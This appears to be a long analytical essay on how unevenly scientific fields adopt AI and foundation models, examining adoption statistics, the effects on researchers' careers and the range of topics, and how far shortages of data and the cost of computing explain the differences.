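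Chemistry uses foundation models more than physics does (0.9% against 0.5%), but physics uses AI methods in general more. The most likely reason is that physicists more often train their own networks, while one ready-made model accounts for much of chemistry's total. That would fit the fine-tuning estimates, which are also higher for physics. Physics is probably not the natural science that uses deep learning least overall.

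Neuroscience is a similar case. It leads the life sciences in its use of AI methods, but its reuse rate is well below that of biochemistry. Many neuroscientists seem to train networks on their own recordings of brain activity, and Synovic and colleagues' example papers for neuroscience all classify such recordings. Trišović and colleagues have no separate category for the field, so its papers are presumably spread over biology, medicine and psychology. Their figures therefore don't show how often neuroscientists use foundation models.

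Agriculture is under 1% for AI methods but third for reused models, probably mostly because of how the categories are drawn. Castro-Torres and colleagues list plant science separately from agriculture, at above 5%. Synovic and colleagues' three agricultural examples cover diseases of mango leaves, plant diseases in general, and pests of passion fruit, all of which could count as plant science. It seems likely that researchers who photograph crops often use deep learning and reuse image models to do it, while much of the rest of agricultural and biological research hardly uses AI.

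Environmental science has the highest adoption of foundation models, but a smaller share of its deep-learning papers reuse pre-trained models than in agriculture. This may be because environmental scientists do a lot of deep learning of every kind, including training their own networks. Ecology, which many people would consider an environmental science, ranks near the bottom in its use of AI methods, and a policy aimed at "environmental science" could easily miss it.

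### Growth rates and levels

Ranking fields by growth gives yet another order. Among fields with enough data, use of unmodified foundation models grew fastest in chemistry, by 162% a year from 2020 to 2023, and in biology, by 107%. In environmental science, where use is highest, it grew by only 14% a year.

Growth of 162% a year multiplies use by 2.62³, or about 18, in three years, while growth of 14% multiplies it by about 1.5. If chemistry and environmental science had reached their 2024 adoption rates after three years of growth at these respective rates, chemistry would have risen from 0.05% to 0.9%, a gain of 0.85 percentage points, and environmental science from 1.3% to 1.9%, a gain of 0.6. The gains would be fairly similar, even though the growth rates differ by a factor of more than ten, because chemistry would have started with only about one paper in 2,000.

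Because the base is so small, the false positives left in the chemistry and biology figures matter a great deal. The true growth was probably even faster, because real adopters were rarer in 2020 than in 2023, so false ones are likely to have made up a larger share of the earlier count. But much of the increase came from a single event, the release of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, so it would be unwise to expect another eighteenfold increase in the next three years.

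Fine-tuning of foundation models grew at different rates from unmodified use. In physics it grew by 63% a year, more than quadrupling over the three years to 2023, though the field's total was still the lowest of the six. In environmental science it grew by 0.6% a year.

Over longer periods, growth is slower and the gaps are smaller. Hao and colleagues compared six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and found that AI's share of papers rose most in biology (52-fold, or an average of about 9% a year) and least in geology (11-fold, or about 5% a year). The share of researchers who use AI also rose least in geology (135-fold), but it rose most in physics (362-fold).

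A small increase in AI use can mean that a field started early. Among the 46 fields that Castro-Torres and colleagues studied, control and systems engineering had the second-highest level of AI use, even though its growth from 2005 to 2024 was the slowest, at just under threefold. AI's share of medical papers grew 20-fold over the same period, but most health fields are still at 3% to 4%. So geology's slow growth in AI use since 1980 is not evidence that it uses little AI today.

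## Within a field, which problems get the tools and which do not?

When chemists use a foundation model, it is usually AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Trišović and colleagues found that three AlphaFold models made up 71% of model adoptions in chemistry papers published since 2023. AlphaFold 2 accounted for 59%. AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how several proteins fit together, added 8%, and AlphaFold 3, which also handles other kinds of molecules, added 4%. In biology the three models made up 59% of adoptions, with shares of 48%, 7% and 4%.

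The average adoption rates for these two fields therefore say more about protein research than about the rest of chemistry or biology. Without AlphaFold, the 2024 rates would be roughly

chemistry: 0.9% × (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.3%

biology: 1.7% × (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.7%

Chemistry would drop from above physics (0.5%) to below it.

The calculation is rough because the percentages are shares of adoptions, not of papers. A paper that uses both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold-Multimer counts as two adoptions, and a paper that uses AlphaFold alongside an image model would still be an adopter without AlphaFold. Both make the calculated remainders too low. But Trišović and colleagues list only the three most-used models in each field, so the remainders still include any rarer relatives of AlphaFold, which has the opposite effect.

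A chemist who works on batteries or polymers has little use for a protein model. Some of these chemists train their own networks or use specialist models that Trišović and colleagues didn't track, but few seem to use the well-known ready-made ones. Models do exist for many other subjects, and *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 2,600 specialized ones across a broad range of disciplines. But a discipline can have a very good model that doesn't help with most of its problems, as chemistry does with AlphaFold.

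### Image models in physics, materials and environmental science

Physics, materials science and environmental science rely less on any one model, but the two most prominent, VGG16 (2014) and ResNet-152 (2015), are old and general. Both were trained to sort everyday photographs into categories, such as breeds of dog. From 2019 to 2024, ResNet-152 was the most-used foundation model in all three fields, with 16% of adoptions in physics and 13% in each of the others. VGG16 accounted for another 7% or 8%. Since 2023, AlphaFold has overtaken ResNet-152 in materials science (16% against 11%).

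Networks trained on photographs are useful when the data are pictures and the scientist wants to know what is in them, as with satellite images of forests or micrographs of alloys. Such a network has already learned to detect edges and textures, which occur in scientific images too, so it needs relatively little further training. It is much less useful to a physicist whose data are lists of particle tracks, or whose problem is a set of equations.

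The age of the models suggests that many of these tasks are fairly simple. Foundation models used in physics papers since 2023 were on average 6.2 years old when the paper came out, compared with 3.5 years in chemistry. Physicists may be missing out on better models, as Trišović and colleagues suspect, or a ten-year-old network may be good enough to tell two kinds of image apart.

Some of this use may not involve reusing trained weights. "ResNet" refers to both a network design and a set of trained weights, and a physicist can build a ResNet and train it from random weights. The second most-used model in physics since 2023, with 5% of adoptions, is an image generator trained on photographs of bedrooms. Physicists are unlikely to have needed images of bedrooms, so they probably took the method from the paper that introduced the model and trained their own networks, which the classifier counted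 as using the model.

### A few large topics

AI papers also cluster by subject. Castro-Torres and colleagues used the topic labels in OpenAlex to calculate the share of each field's papers that fell into its top five topics. In most fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI than among other papers. The gap was smaller in a handful of fields, including computer science and agricultural and biological sciences, but the share was higher for AI papers in every field.

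Papers that use other methods were about as varied as papers that report no method, so the gap isn't simply a feature of empirical research. The gap also appears when all topics are counted instead of only five. Castro-Torres and colleagues calculated each group's Shannon entropy, which is highest when papers are spread evenly over all topics, and found that it was lower for AI papers.

The 20 points may overstate the difference for two reasons. First, Castro-Torres and colleagues compare one family of methods with all other methods combined, and papers that use any single method, such as mass spectrometry, would presumably cluster too. Second, AI can itself be the topic. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers in the natural sciences often carry labels such as "Artificial Intelligence" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition". If a paper on skin lesions and a paper on lung scans both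 get the second label, they count as one topic although they address different medical problems.

Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that between a third and a half of AI papers report a linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, compared with about a quarter of papers that use other methods. They take this as a sign that AI depends on existing ways of analysing data. Many authors may include a regression only to show that their network does better. Even so, the finding suggests that scientists mostly use AI on problems they were already analysing statistically.

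### What AI users gain

Hao and colleagues studied the careers of scientists who use AI and the range of topics that AI papers cover. They analyzed 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The final version of their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

The researchers trained their classifier, BERT, in two rounds. In the first, the positive examples were 26,165 natural-science papers from eight AI journals and conferences, and the negative examples were a random sample of other papers. They then ran the model on all of OpenAlex to find more journals and conferences that publish mostly AI papers, and used these for the second round. One version of the model classified papers by title and another by abstract, and the researchers averaged the two results.

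Twelve experts checked 1,320 papers, with three experts on each. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, and the model scored 0.875 on F1, which combines precision and recall. But AI papers are only 0.75% of the collection, so 1,320 papers chosen purely at random would include about ten. Either the score is based on very few AI papers, or the sample contained extra ones, which raises the same doubt about missed papers as Castro-Torres and colleagues' check.

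Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) gives the averages in physics as 183 citations a year for scientists who use AI and 51 for those who don't. Junior scientists who use AI take 7.33 years on average to lead a project, which Hao and colleagues define as being a paper's last author, compared with 8.70 years for others. The evidence that AI users are more likely to become leaders at all is weaker, because it met only a loose standard of significance (p < 0.2, where 0.05 is usual), and only in four of the six fields.

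Much of the gap in output may come from the study counting anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user. Suppose every paper had a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, whoever wrote it. A scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. AI users would then have published much more on average, even if AI made no one more productive.

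Hao and colleagues also made a fairer comparison. They matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation counts by that point but never used AI. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24% more citations a year. In a similar comparison that matched scientists on early productivity, AI users published 10% more papers. These gains are far smaller than the threefold and nearly fivefold differences, and they may still be too high, because scientists who publish little are more likely to be in the group that never used AI. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

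### Do AI papers cover less ground?

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program called SPECTER 2.0, which turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, so papers with similar text lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers from a field, found their average position *c*, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

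*KE* = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*, and *KE* is the "knowledge extent". They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, so it doesn't show that scientists have abandoned 4.63% of their topics. A cluster of AI papers narrows a field only if scientists write them instead of papers on other topics. Hao and colleagues think that scientists do this, but they didn't track whether individual scientists changed topics.

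The measure also depends on the most distant paper in each sample, which could be an oddity or misclassified. Hao and colleagues partly address this by measuring entropy, or how evenly papers are spread, which was also lower for AI papers. Their results held with a different measure of distance and on the 23.6 million papers in Web of Science.

None of these checks accounts for shared vocabulary. AI papers on any topic use words such as "neural network", "training" and "accuracy", which probably makes them look more alike in a measure based on text. Hao and colleagues may have added to the problem by using BERT to select papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those in AI journals, because a set of papers chosen for similar wording will tend to look narrow. A better test would remove the words about methods before comparing papers.

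Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite each other. Ten papers that cite the same earlier paper form 45 pairs, so a 22% drop would mean, for instance, that seven pairs are linked by a citation instead of nine. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds" of scientists who work on the same popular problems without building on each other's work.

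But we would also expect this if scientists cite AI papers for their tools. Two groups that use AlphaFold on unrelated proteins will both cite it and have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing an AI paper span a slightly wider range of topics (3.46%) than those citing a paper without AI, which fits this explanation.

Nobody seems to have published a formal reply to the study, but other work bears on its conclusions. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks whole fields over time by comparing how often pairs of papers use the same words and technical terms. In physics and mathematics, the average difference between papers hardly changed after ChatGPT came out in 2022. In the health and life sciences, it was already falling and then fell faster. This paper also found that much of the similarity between papers comes from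 their format rather than their topics, which is a reason for caution about any measure based on text. Its results include language models' effects on both writing and research, so they can't show what deep learning as a method has done.

Other writers question whether AI is the cause, or whether the effect will last. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, objects that companies and funders treat AI as a way to speed up science without asking what slows it down. If scientists choose safe questions because funders and journals reward such work, AI may only be helping them do it faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that in some research settings AI has drawn attention to less-explored areas. It also describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which limited AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in well-understood subjects, while sufficiently capable AI leads them to more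 novel research.

Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data is the limited kind. Support vector machines, a way of sorting data into classes that predates deep learning, are among the most common methods. The researchers also found the same narrowing when they looked only at 4.8 million papers published since the start of 2023. But their data stop in early 2025, and AI has become much more capable since then.

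### Problems that already have data

Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to AI work moving to problems that are already rich in data. To test this, they sorted papers into 1,883 topics and looked at what correlated with a topic's share of AI papers. The share was barely correlated with funders' preferences or with how often other scientists cited the topic's non-AI papers (all correlations were below 0.1). Its correlation with data abundance was 0.24 for papers up to 2014, 0.36 for 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 from 2023. Squaring these correlations shows that data abundance accounts for 6%, 13% and 18% of the variation between topics, which leaves most of it unexplained in every period.

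However, Hao and colleagues counted how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in titles and abstracts, not how much data each topic has. People who train networks usually mention their datasets, so a topic with many AI papers could score highly even if its data were scarce. Hao and colleagues appear to have included the AI papers. If so, the correlation would tend to rise as AI papers became more common, even if the data didn't change. Counting the words only in papers without AI would have avoided this, and measuring the size of each topic's public databases would have been better still.

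The explanation is still plausible, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had already worked out, and ResNet and VGG learned from large collections of labelled photographs. Hao and colleagues expect research using AI to neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily limited, but they did not test whether it has.

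## How far does a shortage of data explain the differences?

AlphaFold's developers could train it on a large public archive of protein structures. Most of chemistry and ecology has nothing comparable, so a shortage of data is a natural explanation for why deep learning has spread further in some fields than in others. But a field may lack usable data either because nobody has made the measurements or because people made them and then discarded them, stored them in incompatible formats or restricted access to them.

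### How error falls with more data

Deep networks need many examples because they have so many weights. If a network has 3 million weights and only 100 training images, a vast number of weight settings will fit all 100 images, and many of them will fail on new images. For instance, if the only camera that photographed badgers was pointing at a fallen log, the network may learn to recognise the log instead of the badger. More examples, especially varied ones, rule out more of the settings that would fail on new images.

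A learning curve shows how a model's error on new data changes with the number of training examples, *n*. The usual formula is

error = *a* · *n*⁻ᵇ + *c*

Here *a* sets how large the error is with little data, *b* sets how quickly it falls as data are added, and *c* is the error that remains however many examples are used, for instance because the measurements are noisy. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports values of *b* between 0.07 and 0.35 on real problems. Most of the theoretical work it reviews gives 0.5 or 1, so real networks improve more slowly than theory suggests.

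Halving the reducible part of the error, *a* · *n*⁻ᵇ, requires multiplying *n* by 2^(1/*b*). With *b* = 0.35, halving it once takes about 7.2 times the data, and halving it twice takes about 52 times. With *b* = 0.07, halving it once takes about 20,000 times the data.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 examples and needs 7,200. If the other 6,200 are labelled images in a public archive, downloading them might take an afternoon. An ecologist who collects 1,000 labelled examples per field season would need about six more seasons. A chemist who makes and tests five compounds a week would need about 24 years.

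These figures are only a rough guide. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes three stages. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing. As data is added, the error falls as the formula predicts, then levels off near *c*. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, found that no single formula fits every case and that some models get worse with more data.

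### Protein structures

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a free archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures. It held over 180,000 when a public database of AlphaFold's predictions launched in 2021, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, and now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* reports that about 60,000 structural biologists have contributed. Curators check the entries against community guidelines, and anyone can use them without restriction.

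Few fields could afford to build an archive like the Protein Data Bank (PDB) just to train a network. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* estimates that replacing the PDB would cost more than $23 billion. The archive held about 230,000 structures at the time, so that is roughly $100,000 each. AlphaFold's developers didn't have to pay this, because biologists had spent five decades working out the structures for their own research.

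Protein researchers also had an agreed way to measure progress. In 1994, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis launched the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. Organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet released, and teams submit their predictions before the release, so no one can adjust a method to fit the answers.

The contest's best-known score is called GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and measure how far each amino acid, the building block of proteins, is from its true position. The score is

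GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the true position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 98, the score is 77. Anyone who improved a method could show it with one number that the whole field understood.

AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in 2020 at CASP, a protein structure prediction contest. *The evolving role of structural biology in pharma* attributes its near-experimental accuracy to decades of deposits in the Protein Data Bank. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, also give much of the credit to CASP and think that progress would have been hard to demonstrate without it, even with a sophisticated network. Their view is plausible but hard to test with a single case.

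AlphaFold 2 succeeded when the PDB was 49 years old and CASP was 26, so data and a contest were not enough by themselves. Better methods and more computing power must have mattered too. AlphaFold also learned from millions of protein sequences, which are far cheaper to obtain than structures.

Even protein research has gaps in its data. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites the flexible loops that antibodies use to bind their targets. Training data contain too few examples of these loops, so predictions of their shape are less accurate.

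### Wildlife images and recordings

Camera traps, which photograph whatever animal passes, give ecologists more images than people can sort by hand. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet, a global species classifier, was trained on more than 65 million images. But ecologists often lack enough pictures of the right species in the right places.

Fergus describes a study in which Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 47,279 Canadian camera-trap images of 55 classes. For classes with more than 1,000 training images, the networks recognised 97% of the images on average. For classes with fewer than 500, they recognised 75%, and the results varied widely between classes. The best network's overall accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. A fixed camera photographs the same background thousands of times, and a network can learn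 the background along with the animals.

Models are also hard to test on rare species. Fergus compared four models on 20,212 British images collected by volunteers. Roe deer appeared in 5,361 of the images, but red squirrels appeared in only three, as did muntjac, a small deer. Each set of three came from a single burst of photographs. None of the models named either species correctly. Three nearly identical photographs are too few to show how often the models would fail on other red squirrels. British conservationists particularly need reliable results for red squirrels, because the law protects them and treats grey squirrels as invasive.

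Someone also has to identify the species in the training data. *Transfer Learning for Avian Bioacoustics under Sparse Positive Labels* (2026) describes labelled wildlife audio as expensive to collect. A bird may call only briefly, several species may call at once, and the labels are often incomplete. For many insects and fungi, very few people can identify the species, a shortage biologists call the taxonomic impediment.

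Even careful labels contain mistakes. Fergus checked 48 images that people had labelled as empty but a model had classified as containing an animal, and at least five did contain one. For common animals, software can reduce the work of labelling by choosing which images a person should label. One project that Fergus cites needed only 14,100 labels to match the best accuracy on a collection of 3.2 million images. This helps less with species that cameras rarely photograph.

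### Chemical reactions and materials

Chemists have published millions of reactions, but these records are a poor guide to the outcome of a new one. Liu, Moroz and Isayev (2023), in *The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness in predicting yields*, tried to predict reaction yields, the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. They measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

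The researchers collected 41,239 reactions of one type from the literature, and their best method reached an *R*² of only 0.395. They then tried 4,608 reactions of another type, run by a single laboratory under standardised conditions with automated equipment. The best method reached an *R*² of 0.934 with a ninth of the data. Among the literature reactions, pairs of very similar molecules sometimes gave very different yields, and some yields were unreliable. Removing these cases raised *R*² to only 0.457.

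Consistent data clearly help, but the comparison exaggerates how much. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* (Ismail, Landrum and Riniker, 2026) examines a version of the same automated data set in which every reaction used the same solvent and the same amine, one of the starting materials. When researchers split such data at random, the same molecules appear in both the training and test sets. The 0.934 therefore measures how well a model fills gaps in a small grid of known ingredients, which is much easier than predicting the yield for new molecules.

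Published reactions are also a skewed sample. In *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026) attribute this to chemists preferring familiar reagents and conditions (selection bias) and rarely publishing reactions that fail (reporting bias). *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises an example of selection bias from earlier work by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, in which almost 45,000 of 75,600 recorded reactions of one type used the same reagent. When the researchers reproduced this imbalance in their training data, prediction error rose by about 30%, while a few thousand varied examples reduced it substantially.

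It is less clear how much the missing failures matter. Boser and colleagues consider reporting bias the most harmful of the biases. They hid the failures in an automated data set and developed a method to recover them. The method mixes some known successes, called spies, into the reactions with unknown results and trains a classifier to tell the remaining successes from this mixture. A reaction that scores lower than nearly all the spies probably failed. In their main test, 91% of the reactions they labelled as failures had failed, and they found 66% of the hidden failures. But when Liu and colleagues added artificial failures to their literature data, predictions hardly improved.

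The two results are compatible if published reactions have other problems too, such as missing temperatures and inconsistent measurements. *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction* (Bustillo and Rodrigues, 2023) discusses a deep-learning model that did well on automated experiments but surprisingly badly on a drug company's historical data. Company laboratory notebooks usually record failures, so unpublished failures are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

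Ding cites a more encouraging result from materials science. A model trained on a laboratory's old records, including failures, recommended synthesis conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experts. However, this comparison doesn't include a model trained without the failures, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

Materials scientists have good databases of computed properties but much poorer records of experiments. A calculation can assume a perfect crystal, while a real sample's behaviour also depends on its defects and how it was made. *Lifetime Sample Tracking (LiST)* (2026) reports that instruments come from many manufacturers and use proprietary software and incompatible formats, and that small groups publish their best samples and discard the rest.

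Extracting recipes from published papers recovers only some of this information. In *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025) started with 33,343 recipes that software had extracted from the literature. After they removed ambiguous and inconsistent entries, 18,804 remained, of which only 9,255 (28% of the original number) were distinct.

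### Data that exist but are hard to use

More experiments would help with only some of these problems. Where data are truly scarce, researchers can make measurements specifically to train models. Ding gives the example of Tsuboyama and colleagues, who made about 776,000 measurements of how stably proteins fold, under consistent conditions. This approach works when a robot or a test-tube method can run thousands of experiments at once, so it would not help a project that needs more photographs of red squirrels. Boser and colleagues also note that the equipment for such experiments is too expensive for most chemistry groups.

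Channing and Ghosh regard the shortage of data as largely a social problem, partly because fragmented data need curators and common formats. They describe a project to combine nine files from a public archive of cancer images, which took 329.5 hours of work over six months. Only 41 data fields appeared in three or more of the files.

Other data lack the labels that a question requires. Ding notes that many antibody sequences in large public collections have no record of what the antibody binds to or how strongly. A network trained on them can learn what antibodies look like, but not which one would make a good drug.

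Some data are well organised but closed to most scientists. *Machine learning-guided strategies for reaction conditions design and optimization* describes a model trained on about 10 million reactions from Reaxys, a commercial database. Later researchers could not use the same data to check or improve the model. An open alternative, the Open Reaction Database, was still at an early stage when that review appeared and consisted mostly of reactions extracted from US patents.

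### How pre-training reduces the need for data

A scientist who fine-tunes a pre-trained model starts with features it has already learned from someone else's data. Fergus tested how much this reduces the need for new data, using DeepFaune, an open-weight model that more than 50 French partners built to identify European animals. He fine-tuned it to recognise 28 British classes and tested it on images from other sites. Its F1 score, averaged across species, was 0.839 with 42,719 training images, each cropped to show one animal, and 0.838 with a random tenth of them, or about 150 per class.

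Ten times the data made no visible difference here, although it would have cut the reducible error by 55% if the learning curve with *b* = 0.35 had applied. More images of the same kind therefore probably could not have fixed the remaining errors. Some came from MegaDetector v6, a separate model that finds the animals before DeepFaune names them. It reported animals in 848 of 2,857 empty images, and extra training for DeepFaune would not have changed that. Images from a wider range of sites might still have helped.

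The main benefit of fine-tuning was more precise labels. Fergus's newest version, DeepFaune-UK v1.3, correctly labelled 90.6% of the test images, compared with 56.5% for the latest general version, DeepFaune v1.5.0. The general model lacks some specific labels, such as separate ones for red and grey squirrels, and its accuracy rose to 91.4% when Fergus accepted "squirrel" and other broad answers as correct. Conditions were also favourable, because Britain and France share many of the same animals.

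Pre-training helps less when the new data differ from the data the model was trained on. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a foundation model that can identify over 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps around the world. Without fine-tuning, the model was more than 90% accurate at 161 of them but 50% to 80% accurate at another 162.

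Fine-tuning sometimes reduced accuracy. For 20 cameras, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all the labelled images up to a certain date and tested it on the next period, as an ecologist would in practice. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Some species had barely appeared in the training images, and the scenery and mix of animals changed with the seasons. When the researchers adjusted fewer of the model's weights and gave rare species more influence on training, accuracy rose to 82.2%.

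Bird-sound models face a similar problem. People usually make training recordings by pointing a microphone at one bird, while a recorder left in a forest picks up everything. *Perch 2.0* (2025) therefore tests its animal-sound model on such soundscapes and on other animals, including bats and marine mammals. It recommends that users with few labels leave the model's weights unchanged. The model turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the user compares these lists or trains a simple classifier on them.

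Many scientists work with small tables, such as 200 soil samples with 30 measurements each, rather than with images or sounds. Until recently, deep learning had little to offer them. TabPFN, a model from the company Prior Labs, gets around the lack of data by learning from artificial tables. Its developers generate large numbers of these tables, hide some values in one column of each, and train the network to predict the hidden values. When a scientist gives it a real table, it reads the complete rows and predicts the missing values without further training.

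The first version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* recommends the second version for up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) raises the limits to a million rows and 6,000 columns. On TabArena, a standard set of 51 tables, the best version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the strongest method that isn't a foundation model in 96% of comparisons.

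TabPFN has limits too. Conventional networks that experts have carefully tuned still do better on very large tables. They also do better when predicting for a new group, such as patients at another hospital, or for a later period, although TabPFN-3.5 matches them there on tables of up to 100,000 rows. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no clear advantage for such models on medical records. Channing and Ghosh describe a typical cancer study as having 10,000 genes and 100 patients, which is too many columns even for TabPFN-3.5.

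Still, having only a small table of data is a much weaker reason to avoid deep learning than it was a few years ago. The adoption figures of Trišović and colleagues end in 2024, before the second version of TabPFN appeared in *Nature*, so they cannot show whether scientists have responded to it.

### Physics has the data

A shortage of data does not seem to be the main reason for low use, because physics has abundant data and is not among the heaviest users. The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record petabytes of data every year, and physicists can simulate as many labelled collisions as their computers allow. But Trišović and colleagues found that the fields that adopted foundation models most in 2024 were linguistics (38%), computer science (19%) and engineering (4.3%), with physics far behind.

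Abundant data may even be part of the reason physicists make little use of pre-trained models. Pre-training is most valuable to researchers who have few examples of their own, and physicists with plenty of data can train their own networks. So physics is strong evidence against the idea that more data leads to more use of pre-trained models, but only weak evidence about whether it leads to more use of deep learning in general.

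Physics data are also not always easy to use. Channing and Ghosh describe cosmic-ray experiments whose files were in several incompatible formats, scattered across institutions, and readable only with specialised software. Many other physicists work with small experiments or equations, and the collider's data are no use to them.

A shortage of data doesn't easily explain ecology's low use of deep learning either. Ecologists have tens of millions of labelled animal photographs and several open-weight models that can sort them, yet few ecology papers report using AI. Many ecologists probably study questions that photographs can't answer. Others may have suitable images but lack the time or skills to use the models.

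Differences in data explain fairly well why a model as good as AlphaFold exists for protein structures but not for reaction yields. They explain much less well why scientists don't use the models that exist. A biologist needs no training data to run AlphaFold, and a British ecologist could adapt DeepFaune with about 150 images per species.

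## How far does access to computing power explain them?

How much the cost of computing limits the use of AI in science depends on the size of the model and on whether scientists want to run it, fine-tune it or train a new one. Policy discussions often treat this cost as a major obstacle. Even a biologist who only wants to run AlphaFold needs a suitable computer, though no training data.

### How much memory a model needs

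To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of one or more GPUs. Software usually stores each parameter in 2 bytes. An image model with 60 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-152, therefore needs 0.12 GB, and a language model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the prices at the time of three GPUs common in universities: $1,300 for a desktop card with 24 GB of memory, $4,800 for a workstation card with 48 GB, and $19,000 for a data-centre card with 80 GB. The image model fits on any of these cards or on an ordinary laptop, but the language model needs two data-centre cards.

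Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, takes about eight times as much memory as the weights alone. A common method uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the slope of the error, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of each step. The image model therefore needs about 1 GB and the language model 1.1 TB, which would fill 14 data-centre cards costing $266,000 in total. Training also has to store each layer's intermediate results, which can take more space than the weights when the images are large.

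Some methods avoid most of this memory use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For example, a layer whose weights form a table of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. Together these tables contain 262,144 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original, and only these need the full 16 bytes each. Software can also round each fixed weight to 4 bits, or half a byte.

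The table shows the memory needed if LoRA adds 0.4% to the number of parameters, without counting working memory.

| Parameters | Running the model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.12 GB | 1 GB | 0.12 GB | 0.03 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 112 GB | 14 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 144 GB | 39 GB |

With both methods, a scientist could fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model on a single workstation card if the working memory stays below about 9 GB. But rounding can reduce accuracy, and a small addition to the model may not change it enough if the new data are very different from the old. Training can still be slow because every example has to pass through all the fixed weights.

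Smaller models don't need these methods. A 24 GB desktop card can hold a model of up to 1.5 billion parameters for full fine-tuning, though working memory lowers that limit. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that researchers often fine-tune smaller foundation models on individual computers.

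### Why scientists use small, old models

Most of the models scientists use would fit on that desktop card. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the foundation models adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and about two-fifths had fewer than 100 million. Nearly three-quarters of the models built that year had at least 1 billion. The average model built in 2024 was 6.9 times larger than the average model adopted, whereas in 2015 the average adopted model was 5.4 times larger than the average one built.

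These means are probably geometric, which gives very large models less influence. In computer science, for example, a quarter of the adopted models have at least 2 billion parameters. An ordinary mean would therefore be at least 500 million, but the study reports 137 million.

Trišović and colleagues suggest that the cost and technical demands of large models discourage scientists from using them. That may be part of the reason, but scientists also want different kinds of models from those that developers mostly build. Language models make up 51% of the models built, while image models, which tend to be smaller, account for 62% of scientists' use. Scientists also tend to use models that are 3 to 6 years old by the time their papers come out, and older models are usually smaller. Some of that age comes from the time it takes to finish and publish a study.

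The cost of computing doesn't explain the differences between fields well either. From 2019 to 2024, the average adopted model had 399 million parameters in psychology and 318 million in economics, but only 69 million in physics. Psychologists are unlikely to have better computers than physicists, but they have more text to analyse and can use a large language model on a company's servers without owning a GPU. Adopted models average only 56 million parameters in both environmental science, which has the highest adoption rate among the ranked natural sciences, and materials science, where adoption is low.

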